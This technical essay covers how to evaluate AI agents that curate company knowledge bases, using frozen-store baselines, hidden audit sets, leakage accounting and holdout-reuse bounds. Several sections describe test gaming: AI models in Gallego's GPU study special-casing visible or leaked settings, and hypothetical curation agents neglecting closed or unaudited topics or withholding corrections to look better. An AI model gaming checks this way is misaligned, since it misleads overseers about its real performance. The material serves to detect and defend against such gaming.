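Some agents are meant to save readers effort while keeping accuracy the same. A non-significant difference is poor evidence that accuracy is unchanged, because a ten-question test will hardly ever produce a significant one. The company should decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy it would accept, then check that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. If the limit is 3 points, 16% of answers differ between the two stores, and accuracy has not really changed, the test needs about 1,400 questions.

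The limit on acceptable quality loss should apply to correctness alone. Cochran set the limit at 0.5 points on an eight-point quality scale, and the fully restructured wiki passed easily, with a difference of +0.01 (interval −0.27 to +0.26). But that scale included points for citations and brevity. On correctness and completeness, which made up four of the eight points, the restructured wiki scored 0.18 lower, and the interval (−0.33 to −0.05) excluded zero.

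### Frozen copies, closed topics and human upkeep

A frozen copy is easy to make and allows exact pairing. Its main fault is that it goes stale, which exaggerates the agent's contribution. Suppose the correct answers to 2% of questions change each month. After six months, about 11% have changed, and a frozen store's accuracy has fallen from 75% to about 66%. An agent that only pasted in HR announcements could appear to have gained almost 9 points, even though employees would have made most of those updates without it.

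The company can reduce this bias by reporting results separately for questions whose answers have changed and those whose answers have not. It can also update the frozen copy with any changes people make independently of the agent. Taking a new snapshot every quarter is only a limited help, because each one already contains the agent's earlier edits and so a comparison with it measures only the latest quarter's work. The company should keep the original snapshot as well.

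Another option is to close some topics to the agent. The company divides its store into, say, 40 topics, picks some at random and lets only people edit those. It picks at random because a vendor would prefer to work on the topics that are easiest to improve. Employees still use a single live store, so the company can measure how well they do instead of relying on an AI reader. It then compares the change in accuracy in the open topics with the change in the closed ones.

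The number of topics limits this design's precision, however many questions employees ask. Suppose the change in accuracy over a quarter varies between topics with a standard deviation of 6 points. With 20 topics open and 20 closed, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5.3 points. With 36 open and 4 closed, the gain would have to be about 9 points for the same chance of detection. If the agent is useful, closing half the store sacrifices much of its benefit, so this design suits a trial of a few months better than permanent monitoring.

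Edits to one topic also affect others. A better travel page may help people with expenses, a closed topic, and the comparison then understates the agent's benefit. Edits can also harm other topics. On a second set of test documents, Pan and Yu found that accuracy on subjects the agent had not worked on fell from 0.765 to 0.718, which they explain by its new index pages taking up places in the search results. In a comparison between topics, such harm would make the agent look better. If open topics gain 3 points and closed topics lose 5 because of crowded search results, the measured benefit is 8 points.

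To detect spillover, the company can run questions about closed topics against both the live store and the frozen copy. The results should match, except where people have updated the live store. The company can also limit spillover by keeping heavily linked topics together when it chooses which to close, and by blocking merges between open and closed topics.

An agent can even gain by letting the closed topics get worse. For example, an agent that normally collects corrections from employees' chats might start passing on only those for topics it is allowed to edit. Human editors might also assume that the agent is looking after everything and stop checking their own pages. If both groups of topics start at 75% and the closed ones fall to 70%, the agent is 5 points ahead even though it improved nothing.

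The company should therefore report the accuracy of each group as well as the difference, send corrections for closed topics directly to people, and check that those people spend as much time editing as before. It could also let the agent edit every topic in a working copy and have the publishing software hold back its changes to closed topics, so that the agent can't tell which topics are closed. The held-back edits may leave some broken links, which somebody has to check for.

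Preventing decay is a benefit if nobody else would have done it. To find out, the company needs a baseline: a second copy of the store that the usual editors maintain for as many hours as they did before the company introduced the agent. This baseline comes closest to showing whether the agent is a better use of money than people, but it is also the most expensive. Twenty hours of editing a week at €40 an hour would cost €10,400 over a 13-week quarter.

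Human upkeep is hard to reproduce realistically. Editors who know they are competing with an AI agent may work harder than usual, or lose interest because no employee reads their copy. They also miss the complaints that normally prompt corrections, unless the company forwards every complaint to both the editors and the agent. A sensible compromise is to run this comparison once, before signing a large contract, and to use a frozen copy with human updates for routine checks.

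### Pan and Yu's frozen-store exam

Pan and Yu provide the most direct test so far of whether an agent's curation helps a reader. Their main store held 5,864 unlinked one-sentence documents about 500 fictional people. For each of 100 training questions, the agent tried to answer, saw the correct answer, and then had up to 30 actions to search and edit the store. It went through all the questions twice.

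Pan and Yu then froze the store and examined a separate reader that could neither edit documents nor see the correct answers. The reader also took the exam with the original store. In the four groups of questions, the results depended on how many of the keys (such as people or places) training had covered:

| Questions | F1 with original store | F1 with curated store | Change in reader's actions |
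|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in training | 0.618 | 0.912 | −25% |
| New, both keys covered | 0.765 | 0.941 | −12% |
| New, one key covered | 0.647 | 0.706 | −2% |
| New, neither key covered | 0.794 | 0.765 | +2% |

The groups differ somewhat in difficulty, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Of the changes in the reader's actions, only the 25% reduction was statistically significant. The overall pattern fits what the agent built, which was mostly index pages, such as a list of everyone who lives in a particular city. These pages help with new questions about that city but not about another.

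Pan and Yu also compared their agent's store with an automatic index, adapted from a system called HippoRAG. The index links every document to the names it mentions without seeing any questions, and it costs almost nothing to build. Averaged over all four groups, F1 was 0.706 with the original store, 0.831 with the agent's store and 0.919 with the automatic index. Pan and Yu point out that their agent had indexed only about a quarter of the documents, and they expect more training to narrow the gap. They may be right, but a company that compared the agent's store only with the original would have missed a better and cheaper option.

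In the early run where F1 fell by 17 points, Pan and Yu had not yet told the agent to avoid unnecessary documents, and it added so many that they pushed one another down in the search results. Inspecting the edits one by one would probably not have revealed this problem.

The figures would probably be different in a company. The main results come from a single training run, and another run might have produced a noticeably different store. The documents are short template sentences such as "Alice Johnson's job is arborist", which are much easier to search and index than real policies. The agent and the reader also used the same model, GPT-5 mini. A second set of documents and questions, from a generator that Pan and Yu did not write, gave similar results on trained questions (0.728 to 0.880). This is some reassurance, but the second set did not test natural text either.

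Using invented people kept the model from answering from prior knowledge. GPT-5 mini could answer typical questions from a public quiz dataset almost perfectly without documents, which left a store little room to improve its score. The example company should also run its questions once with no store. If the reader can already explain how to make a pivot table, that question can't be used to measure curation.

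The results also show that a baseline only partly protects against gaming. It reveals when an agent has raised page counts or freshness dates without helping readers, and it keeps easy questions from inflating the agent's measured benefit, but it does not stop an agent from concentrating on the questions in the test.

### Context files and agent skills

Software developers have already run large comparisons of this kind on documents written for AI agents. A context file, often called AGENTS.md, gives a coding agent an overview of a project and instructions for working on it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from lesser-known ones.

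Files written by AI models lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, but neither change was significant (p = 0.87 and 0.37). These files raised the cost per task by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers, available only for the second set, raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.21). The developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones.

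Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents followed the instructions, running more tests and reading more files, but the overviews didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. The introductions and directory pages that curation agents write could have the same problem. Even if the pages are accurate and a reader consults them faithfully, their only effect may be to raise the cost.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a later study, also found no measurable benefit. Khatri tested Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks, 15 of them with both agents. Claude Code solved 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The agents did no better in a third condition, where they could open wiki pages on demand.

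This is weak evidence by itself, because Khatri calculated that the experiment would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri advises adding tasks and says that more repeats barely help, but in the paper's own simulation, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. Adding tasks is still better if the results are to apply beyond the original 17.

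In the near misses Khatri describes, the agents generally had the facts they needed but made programming mistakes, so a better context file could not have helped. Before paying for 800 reference answers, a company should look at a few dozen wrong answers and check that missing or confusing documents caused them. If the reader had the right page open and misread it, a better reader may be the cheaper solution.

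*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a more favourable result for a different type of document, the skill. A skill is a package of instructions for a particular kind of task, often with scripts and reference material. Cheng and colleagues ran 87 tasks with and without their accompanying skills, using nine combinations of model and agent software. Skills raised the success rate in all nine, by 4.6 to 19.5 points.

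Results varied widely around the averages. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. On one scheduling task, DeepSeek's model succeeded in all three attempts without skills. With them, it tried the mathematical method they recommended and ran out of time in all three attempts.

Some of these reversals are probably noise. If an agent has a 50% chance of success in both conditions and makes three attempts in each, its number of successes will differ between them 69% of the time. The baseline is also flawed because the prompt told the agent to consult and use skills only when skills were provided. The measured gain therefore reflects the combined effect of the skills and the instruction. A company can avoid this by giving its reader the same instruction to search the store in both conditions.

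Skills most likely did better than context files because they fitted the tasks. The benchmark supplied skills relevant to each task, whereas a context file describes a whole project, much of which the agent could discover for itself. Cheng and colleagues also tried skills from public marketplaces on 23 of the tasks. The skill ranked most relevant raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 36.2% to 42.0%, compared with 49.3% for the benchmark's own skill, and lowered a smaller Qwen model's rate from 17.4% to 14.5%. A vendor's results from one customer's store may therefore not hold for another's.

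### Repeating the comparison

A good result after one month may not last. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, let four AI agents manage their own notes while solving a long series of visual puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the test puzzles without notes, peaked at 80% with them, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, keeping part of its gain. GLM 5.2 ended where it started, at 22%. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from a peak of 40% to 18%, below its 28% without notes.

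The peaks are partly luck, so these figures slightly exaggerate the decline. But a separate experiment with GPT-5.4 also found that repeated rewriting lowered accuracy. The model scored 43.2% when it repeatedly rewrote its notes, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not rewrite them, and 76.6% when it kept the original records.

Repeated rewriting could plausibly damage a knowledge base too, because each rewrite can lose a condition or an exception, and the next one starts from the damaged version. However, company policies differ from puzzle-solving notes, and a curation agent need not rewrite every page it touches. The example company's agent could edit every document once in 20 weeks, so a quarterly comparison seems reasonable, with the original documents kept as a baseline and a source for repairs.

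### Working out the break-even point

Even a curated store that helps readers may cost more than it saves. Pan and Yu calculate a break-even point in tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge for language models. Their agent used 18.8 million tokens to curate the store, and the reader then used 5,466 fewer tokens per question on trained questions. Curation therefore broke even after 18,800,000 / 5,466, or about 3,400 questions.

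The example company's employees ask that many questions in less than a week. But the calculation applies only to questions like those in training. If such questions make up a tenth of the total, the agent takes about seven weeks to break even, and if there are none, it may never do so. Context files made each task more expensive, so they produced no saving.

A company whose agent works continuously has to compare weekly costs with weekly savings. Suppose each of the 1,000 weekly edits costs €0.50 in computing, and staff spend ten hours a week supervising the agent at €40 an hour. The total is €900 a week, or €0.18 for each of the 5,000 questions. To break even, the agent has to save employees an average of 16 seconds per question, including all the questions it doesn't help with, or prevent mistakes of equal value. Writing 800 new reference answers every quarter would raise the required saving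 to about 24 seconds.

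## Building an audit set the agent cannot see or guess

An agent that knows a company's 800 test questions can write good answers to them into the store and neglect everything else. It will then easily beat a frozen copy, even if the rest of the comparison is fair. A hidden audit set prevents this only if the questions are hard to predict and nobody who influences the agent can read them.

### Collecting questions and answers

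*Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test set as a large number of real questions from a query log, with expert answers. Cochran came fairly close on a small scale, taking about half of the 40 questions for the 709-page wiki from logged queries. Cochran wrote the rest so that the full set had ten questions of each of four types: those that one page answers, those that require combining several pages, those about an earlier state of affairs, and those that require collecting facts from across the wiki.

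A query log alone misses much of what an agent can damage. The example company might build its 800 questions like this:

1. Draw 400 at random from the questions employees asked last month, and remove personal details.
2. Save a copy of the curated store, then draw 200 from the questions employees ask during the following week.
3. Pick 100 documents at random from the original store, however rarely people open them, and have someone who knows the subject write a question about each.
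4. Pick 100 documents that the agent has deleted or merged, and write a question about each.
5. Have experts answer every question from primary records, such as the signed policy or the payroll system.
6. Have a second expert answer a sample independently, and correct or drop the questions on which the two disagree.

An audit can use next week's questions, which the agent can't have read yet. It may have already read last month's in the query log. If readers get 82% right on the old questions and 76% on the new ones, the agent may only be patching the gaps it has seen. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025, *SIGIR 2025*) used the same principle in a contest for question-answering systems. They gave 25 teams 500 unseen questions and two hours to answer them, which left little time for tuning.

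The 200 questions from steps 3 and 4 don't represent normal traffic, so the company should report their results separately. With only 100 questions in a group, the margin of error on accuracy is about 8 points either way, but 100 is enough to detect damage that happens regularly. If 5% of deletions removed something readers still need, 100 randomly chosen deletions would include at least one such deletion more than 99% of the time.

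Experts should work from primary records because the store's own pages may be wrong or out of date. *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* (Saxena, Maurya et al., 2025) describes an evaluation at Microsoft of agents that move software services to a new platform. Developers compiled the reference changes by hand and included obsolete files that were still in the code repositories. An expert who looks up the expenses limit in the company wiki could easily copy an outdated figure in the same way.

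Cochran also gave each reference answer a checklist of facts it had to include. For a question about parental leave, these might be the number of weeks, the notice period and the Berlin exception. A checklist makes it harder for a fluent but incomplete answer to pass.

### How the questions leak

One or two people outside the team that runs the agent should hold the set, in an account that neither the agent nor its developers can open. They can record a digital fingerprint of the files before grading starts, as Cochran did, so anyone can check that nobody changed an answer after seeing the results.

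Running the audit can expose the questions to the agent. Many curation agents read the query log to learn what employees can't find. If the AI reader uses the company's normal search, all 800 audit questions will appear in that log, and the agent may write a page for each. The company should run the audit on copies of the stores, with a separate log.

Outside providers keep logs too. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reports that its developers ran some of their private problems in OpenAI's chat interface early in the project. OpenAI used those chats for training, but not requests sent through its API. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that testing a commercial model always requires sending the questions to someone else's servers. A company that doesn't want to rely on the provider's privacy settings can run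 an open-weight reader on its own machines.

Failure reports are harder to control because developers have a good reason to want them. A report that readers couldn't find the notice period for parental leave in Berlin reveals an audit question. The company can instead report results by department and type of failure, and retire any question it has to show. Task instructions can also leak audit content if someone who has seen the audit adds a line telling the agent to pay extra attention to parental leave.

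The store may contain the answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested web-searching agents on public medical exam questions. They distinguish three degrees of leakage: the search finds a site that hosts the test, a page with the text of the question, or a page with both question and answer. On one older set, an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, and when it found an answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. Overall, leakage raised scores by up to 4%.

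In a company, this could happen if the evaluators save their spreadsheet in the knowledge base and the curation agent turns it into a list of frequently asked questions. Wang and colleagues looked for leaks by measuring the longest stretch of text that a page shares with a question, then had an AI model check whether the page contained the answer. The company can scan its knowledge base in the same way. Some matches will be false alarms, because the audit questions come from real employees and the agent may have found the same wording in a legitimate source, so someone has to check the history of each flagged page.

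Public question sets cannot replace a private one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, was given one problem from a well-known programming test, answered it, and then wrote out the next problems in order.

Developers still need questions to practise on. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of Thai law, keeps 500 questions hidden and releases a second set with the same mix of subjects. A company can do the same and compare the agent's scores on the two sets. If the agent scores 88% on the practice questions and 79% on the hidden ones, the developers have probably tuned it to the practice set. To find out whether the hidden set has leaked, the company has to compare the agent's score on it with its score on newly written questions.

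### Gallego's hidden tests for GPU programs

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows in detail how a hidden test can fail. Three AI models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up GPU programs in 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. Each task had a few visible settings, such as problem sizes, and one hidden setting.

In each round, a model received the best program so far and its measured speeds on the visible settings, and proposed a new version. The software kept the new version if it scored better. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the best program once on the hidden setting. Nobody asked the models to game the test, and the cryptography tasks explicitly required programs to work for any setting.

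In 53 runs, the winning program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the visible settings. On the hidden setting, 16 of those 53 winners (30%) either were less than 5% faster or gave wrong results. The other 37 gave correct results and were still at least 5% faster, so the process usually produced real improvements.

In nine of the 16, the model had tuned the program for the visible settings and neglected the others. One of Opus's programs checked whether a certain parameter was 2, as it was in every visible setting, and took a fast route if so. It ran eight times faster than the starting program on the visible settings and 10% slower on the hidden one, where the parameter was 3. Another had no such check but used a routine that was fast when called a few times. The hidden setting required many more calls, and the program ran at a third of its original speed.

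Two programs gave wrong results in code that no visible setting had run. In three others, the method suited a pattern in the visible data. One of these, from Gemini, was nearly seven times faster when data spread evenly over its buckets, but only 2% faster when 38% of the data landed in a single bucket. The last two failures were harmless, because the hidden setting had already reached the limit of the chip's memory, which left almost no room for improvement.

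A fourth kind of shortcut passed the test. Three of the task descriptions named the hidden setting by mistake, and four winning programs contained a special route for it. These four programs count among the 37 successes, so the 30% understates how often the models took shortcuts.

Gallego then ran these three tasks again with all three models, once with the original description and once with the hidden setting removed from it. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winners had a special route for the hidden setting. All four routes disappeared when the descriptions no longer named it. The number of programs that passed rose only from seven to eight, since most of the models could write a good general program anyway.

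In one case the leak had concealed a real weakness. On an encryption task, GPT-5.5's program was 2.31 times as fast as the starting program when the description named the hidden setting, and 0.68 times as fast when it did not. But Opus and Gemini failed the same task with the leak and passed without it. Each combination was run only once, so the change in any one program's speed could be largely chance. The fact that all four special routes disappeared is stronger evidence.

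Some hidden settings were still predictable after the leak was removed. On a digital-signature task, GPT-5.5 prepared for the hidden length of 32 bytes, presumably because it is a standard length. GPT-5.5 had tuned its program for every length it listed, so it earned its good result. But a program tuned only for the standard lengths would also have passed. Two other tests revealed neglected settings only because their sizes, 192 and 1,536, were not the powers of two that the models had expected.

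If a hidden value is drawn from 100,000 equally likely possibilities, a program that names ten values has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. If the hidden value comes from a public list of five, the program can name all five. Gallego proves a version of this result, along with a bound on how much leaked feedback can inflate a score. The proof covers shortcuts that name particular values, but not methods suited to a general pattern, such as evenly spread data.

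Stricter instructions didn't help much. One task forbade hard-coding values, so the winner read the value at runtime and branched on it.

Gallego used a single chip and mostly a single run per combination, so the 30% is a rough figure. An AI auditor classified the failures, and a second, independent AI auditor agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Gallego also repeated three of Opus's runs. In one, the model neglected the same setting again, with almost the same loss of speed, although it took a different shortcut. In another, a good program reappeared, and the third run produced no improvement.

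### Guessable topics in a knowledge base

All of this evidence comes from code. Gallego expects similar shortcuts in other systems whose solutions can be programs, but has not tested knowledge bases. A curation agent can't write a page that checks which setting it is running under, but it can choose which pages to work on, and it can predict most of an audit set from the query log.

Suppose the 200 most common topics account for 70% of employees' questions. The agent improves the pages on these topics and raises accuracy on them from 75% to 85%. It neglects the other topics, where pages go out of date and careless merges drop exceptions, and accuracy there falls from 75% to 60%. An audit drawn only from normal traffic would show 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 60 = 77.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. No audit questions have leaked, and the gain is real for the average question. A company might accept lower accuracy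 on the other topics in exchange for this gain, but it should know about the drop.

Basing audit questions on randomly chosen documents keeps the agent from guessing which documents the audit will cover. To prepare for a question about any of 20,000 documents, it has to maintain the whole store, which is what the company wants. Keeping the questions secret isn't enough, because the agent can guess that employees will ask about holidays and expenses.

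Each of Gallego's failures suggests a type of question to include:

| Failure in the GPU programs | Possible counterpart in a store | Questions that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast on visible settings, slow elsewhere | The agent polishes popular topics and neglects the rest | Questions about randomly chosen documents |
| Wrong where nobody measured | A merge loses the Berlin leave rule | Questions about exceptions on merged pages |
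| Special route for a disclosed setting | A new page answers one leaked question | New questions about related facts |
| Method suits a pattern in the data | Short question-and-answer pages suit simple questions | Comparisons, counts and questions that need several pages |

Varying the kind of question matters more than varying the wording, since ten versions of "how much holiday do I get?" all lead to the same page. In Cochran's experiment, the restructured wiki scored slightly higher than the original on questions that one page answers (7.00 against 6.83 out of 8), but lower on questions that collect facts from many pages (5.37 against 5.70). With ten questions of each type, these differences could be chance, but an audit with only single-page questions could not have detected the second one.

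DataMorgana, the question generator that Filice and colleagues built, picks a type of user and several features of the question at random, then picks a document and has a language model write questions to fit. The features include whether the question calls for a short fact or an explanation, whether the user gives some background, and whether the wording resembles the document's. The example company could use new employees, managers and contractors as its user types. A contractor who asks about claiming a train fare may need a different page from a manager who asks the same thing.

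The audit should count the reader's searches as well as correct answers. Eight of Gallego's nine programs with neglected settings gave correct results on the hidden setting but ran slower than the starting program. Similarly, after a reorganisation, a store may still contain the dismissal procedure, but the reader may need 12 searches to find it instead of three.

Whoever reviews the 48 answers that were wrong only with the curated store should also record a cause for each. Gallego's auditors checked a fixed list of causes in order and had to cite specific evidence in the program. Here, the evidence would be the page and the edit responsible. Suppose 20 errors come from bad merges, 6 from new pages that crowd out better ones, 10 from the reader misreading a correct page, and 12 from outdated reference answers. The agent then caused 26 of the 48 errors, and the company knows which of the agent's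 behaviors to correct.

### When the right answer changes

Reference answers go out of date, which penalises the agent for updating pages correctly. If the daily meal allowance rises from €28 to €32 and the agent updates the page, the reader will answer €32. If the reference answer is still €28, that answer will be scored as wrong and the frozen store's €28 as right.

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five public question sets released between 2017 and 2023. Among questions whose answers can change over time, 24% to 64% of the reference answers were out of date by July 2025. On 8% to 24% of these questions, depending on the model and the question set, the model gave an up-to-date answer that was marked wrong against the old reference. These figures are approximate because the current answers came from an automatic search that was right only about 90% of the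 time.

At the earlier rate of 2% a month, about 91 of the example company's 800 answers will be outdated after six months. If an up-to-date curated store let readers answer 79% of those 91 questions correctly, it would lose about 72 marks, or 9 percentage points, when marked against the outdated answers. That is more than twice the 4-point gain the company was trying to measure.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues deal with this by dating every question and grading it against the law in force on that day. When they gave 13 models the current text of an amended law instead, the average score fell by 0.25 on a ten-point scale. The whole loss came from amendments that changed the rule rather than only its wording. Comparing only which sections the models cited did not detect the problem. In a company, checking that the reader opened the right page would miss the same kind of problem.

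The fall was larger, at 0.79 points, when the law had since been repealed and the current text contained nothing to cite. An employee claiming expenses for a trip in March may also need the rules that applied in March. Some audit questions should therefore cover old policies, to check that the agent archives them instead of erasing them.

For each answer, the company should note the primary record it came from, the dates it applies to and when someone last checked it. The record's owner can then warn the evaluators when the record changes. Without such warnings, the evaluators would have to recheck every answer, which would take about 27 hours for 800 answers at two minutes each.

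### Refreshing the set and comparing versions

Replacing a quarter of the questions every three months would take experts at the example company about 33 hours each time, compared with 133 for an entirely new set. The company could also use the 600 remaining questions to compare results between the old and new versions.

AI models can draft the replacements. Saxena and colleagues describe a system that generates test cases from current requirements documents and from real changes by developers. When someone edits a document to reflect a changed requirement, the system updates the test cases. Judged against sets that developers had compiled by hand for four software services, everything the system included was correct, but it found only 25% to 67% of what the developers had listed. Generated questions are therefore better as an addition to experts' questions than as a substitute for them.

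The generator should work from original documents and new policy announcements. If it works from the curated store, it will never produce questions about anything the agent has deleted. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes two other useful precautions from a test of phone-operating agents. Experts check every generated task, and each new version of the test follows stated quotas for task types, so everyone knows how it differs from the last.

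An audit of a curation agent has to detect harm, so it should keep questions that every reader gets right. If the agent later makes a bad deletion, readers can start getting some of those questions wrong. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a question only if at least one reference model succeeds on it between 20% and 80% of the time, which makes sense for comparing models but would remove these questions from an audit.

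A new set may be harder than the old one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two ways from educational testing to link their scores: include some of the same questions in both sets, or give both sets to the same test-takers. Carmel and colleagues included 105 shared questions in the sets for their morning and afternoon sessions. The example company can also use its frozen copy as a shared test-taker, as long as it leaves out questions whose answers have changed since the copy was made.

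Suppose the frozen copy scores 75% on the old set and 68% on the new one, while the curated store scored 79% last quarter on the old set and now scores 74% on the new one. The curated store appears to have got worse, but the new questions are harder. The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, treats the log-odds of a correct answer as

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

A rough calculation from the frozen copy's average results implies that difficulty rose by 0.345, so an unchanged curated store would score about 72.7% on the new set. The actual score of 74% is slightly better, but with 800 questions the difference could easily be chance.

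This calculation assumes that the new set shifts every store's score by the same amount. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found that this assumption failed for a revised test of how long a task AI systems can complete. Among the seven systems that had taken both versions, the new version stretched the differences by about 21% on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take 23 to 31 systems that had taken both versions, depending on the test. A company with two or three stores can't check for this, so it should base important decisions on comparisons of the curated and frozen stores on the same questions at the same time.

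Changing the judge model can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that upgrading a judge within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of five such shifts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends trying a new judge on a fixed set of answers before using it. If all the scores have moved by about the same amount, the company can adjust for the difference. If the ranking of the answers has changed, it has to regrade the old ones. If the new judge cannot tell good answers from bad, the company should not use it.

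## How often a hidden audit set can be used

A hidden audit set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody outside the audit team ever sees a question. Suppose the agent's developers try a new version every week, learn only whether it beat the last one on the hidden questions, and always keep the winner. Some versions will win partly by luck, as happens when a team picks the best of 20 prompts, so after a year score inflation may leave the audit score well above the performance employees get from the store.

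How large it can become depends on how much the released results reveal. Gallego, whose experiments with GPU programs showed how hidden tests fail, measures this in leaked bits. A result with n possible values leaks at most log₂ n bits, and the bits from successive results add up:

- "Pass" or "fail" leaks 1 bit.
- "Better", "unchanged" or "worse" leaks 1.6 bits.
- An accuracy figure to a tenth of a percentage point leaks about 10 bits.
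- A list of which of 500 questions readers got wrong leaks up to 500 bits, even if it gives only the question numbers.

Decisions leak information too. In *The Price of Choosing Examples*, Li and Long (2026) count leaked bits in a similar way for prompt tuning. By their rule, choosing the best of 20 prompts on the same questions counts as log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, even if the developers never see a score. Testing the chosen prompt once on fresh questions adds none.

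The total leakage can grow quickly. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) analyses 574 runs of a benchmark of about 520 questions for a deployed analytics agent. If developers saw a 10-bit score after every run, the benchmark has leaked 5,740 bits.

### Two designs from 2015

A holdout set is data set aside for testing. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used data with no pattern in it to show how badly reusing a holdout set can mislead. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with a random label and 10,000 random variables. A simulated analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier can average better than 50% on new data of this kind.

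Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. In a company, the developers would have a practice set they can study freely, and the program would handle each new version like this:

1. It scores the version on both the practice set and the hidden set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, it reports only the practice score.
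3. If they differ by more, it reports the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Developers whose practice scores are accurate learn almost nothing about the hidden questions, so they can test against them very often. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout's reports stayed close to the true 50%. The formal guarantee is much less useful at a company's scale, because the theorem requires about 26 million hidden questions for 52 versions, a budget of five and an error of at most 5 points. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and a company that copies the design would have to do the same.

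*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that margin. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 78%, an entry that scores 79.5% still shows as 78%, and one that scores 82.7% shows as 82%. A team's published score can rise only a limited number of times between 0% and 100%, so even a long series of entries reveals little about the hidden test set.

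A variant requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference between the two entries, instead of a fixed margin. If two versions of a store give different results on 16% of 500 questions, the margin is about 1.8 points.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits the majority vote of the lists it kept. On an ordinary leaderboard, this inflates the attacker's score by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while accuracy on other questions stays at about 50%. The Ladder kept the inflation small, because each new best score is harder for a random list to beat. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real entries from a photo-rating competition, the rankings barely changed.

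The Ladder never shows that a version has become worse, which is a drawback for a company. If an agent ruined half the store, its published score would still be its previous best. Somebody outside the development team therefore has to see the actual score.

Feedback also has to count toward the usage limit of everyone who shares it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. For example, a vendor that enters a trial under three product names gets three sets of results.

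### A limit on score inflation

Gallego's bound applies to any way of releasing results. Let N be the number of questions, B the range of the score on each one (1 if it runs from 0 to 1), k the number of leaked bits, and β the chance of error that the company accepts. With probability at least 1 − β, no version's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

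The proof takes four steps:

1. Take a single version that the developers chose before the company drew its questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its measured score exceeds its true score by r or more is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²).
2. Now let the developers react to results. Their possible choices form a tree: one version in the first week, one of two in the second week depending on whether the first passed, one of four in the third, and so on. After k bits, the tree contains at most 2^(k+1) versions, including the one they started from.
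3. The hidden questions influence which branch the developers follow, but not which versions are in the tree. Step 1 therefore applies to every version in it, and the chance that any of them is inflated by r or more is at most 2^(k+1) × e^(−2Nr²/B²).
4. Set this chance equal to β and solve for r.

The proof requires only that the developers' choices depend on the hidden questions through the released results alone. The developers don't have to plan the tree in advance, and their intentions don't matter.

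Suppose the example company has 500 hidden questions, scores each from 0 to 1, and accepts a 5% chance of error:

| Results released in a year | Leaked bits | Maximum inflation |
|---|---|---|
| None before the final score | 0 | 0.06 |
| 12 monthly pass/fail results | 12 | 0.11 |
| 52 weekly pass/fail results | 52 | 0.20 |
| 52 weekly scores of 10 bits each | 520 | 0.60 |

After a year of weekly pass/fail results, the company can be confident only that a store measured at 79% is really above 59%. If it receives weekly numerical scores instead, the guarantee is nearly worthless after a year. For She and Lin's benchmark, 5,740 leaked bits would give a limit on the error of almost 2, even though the score can't exceed 1.

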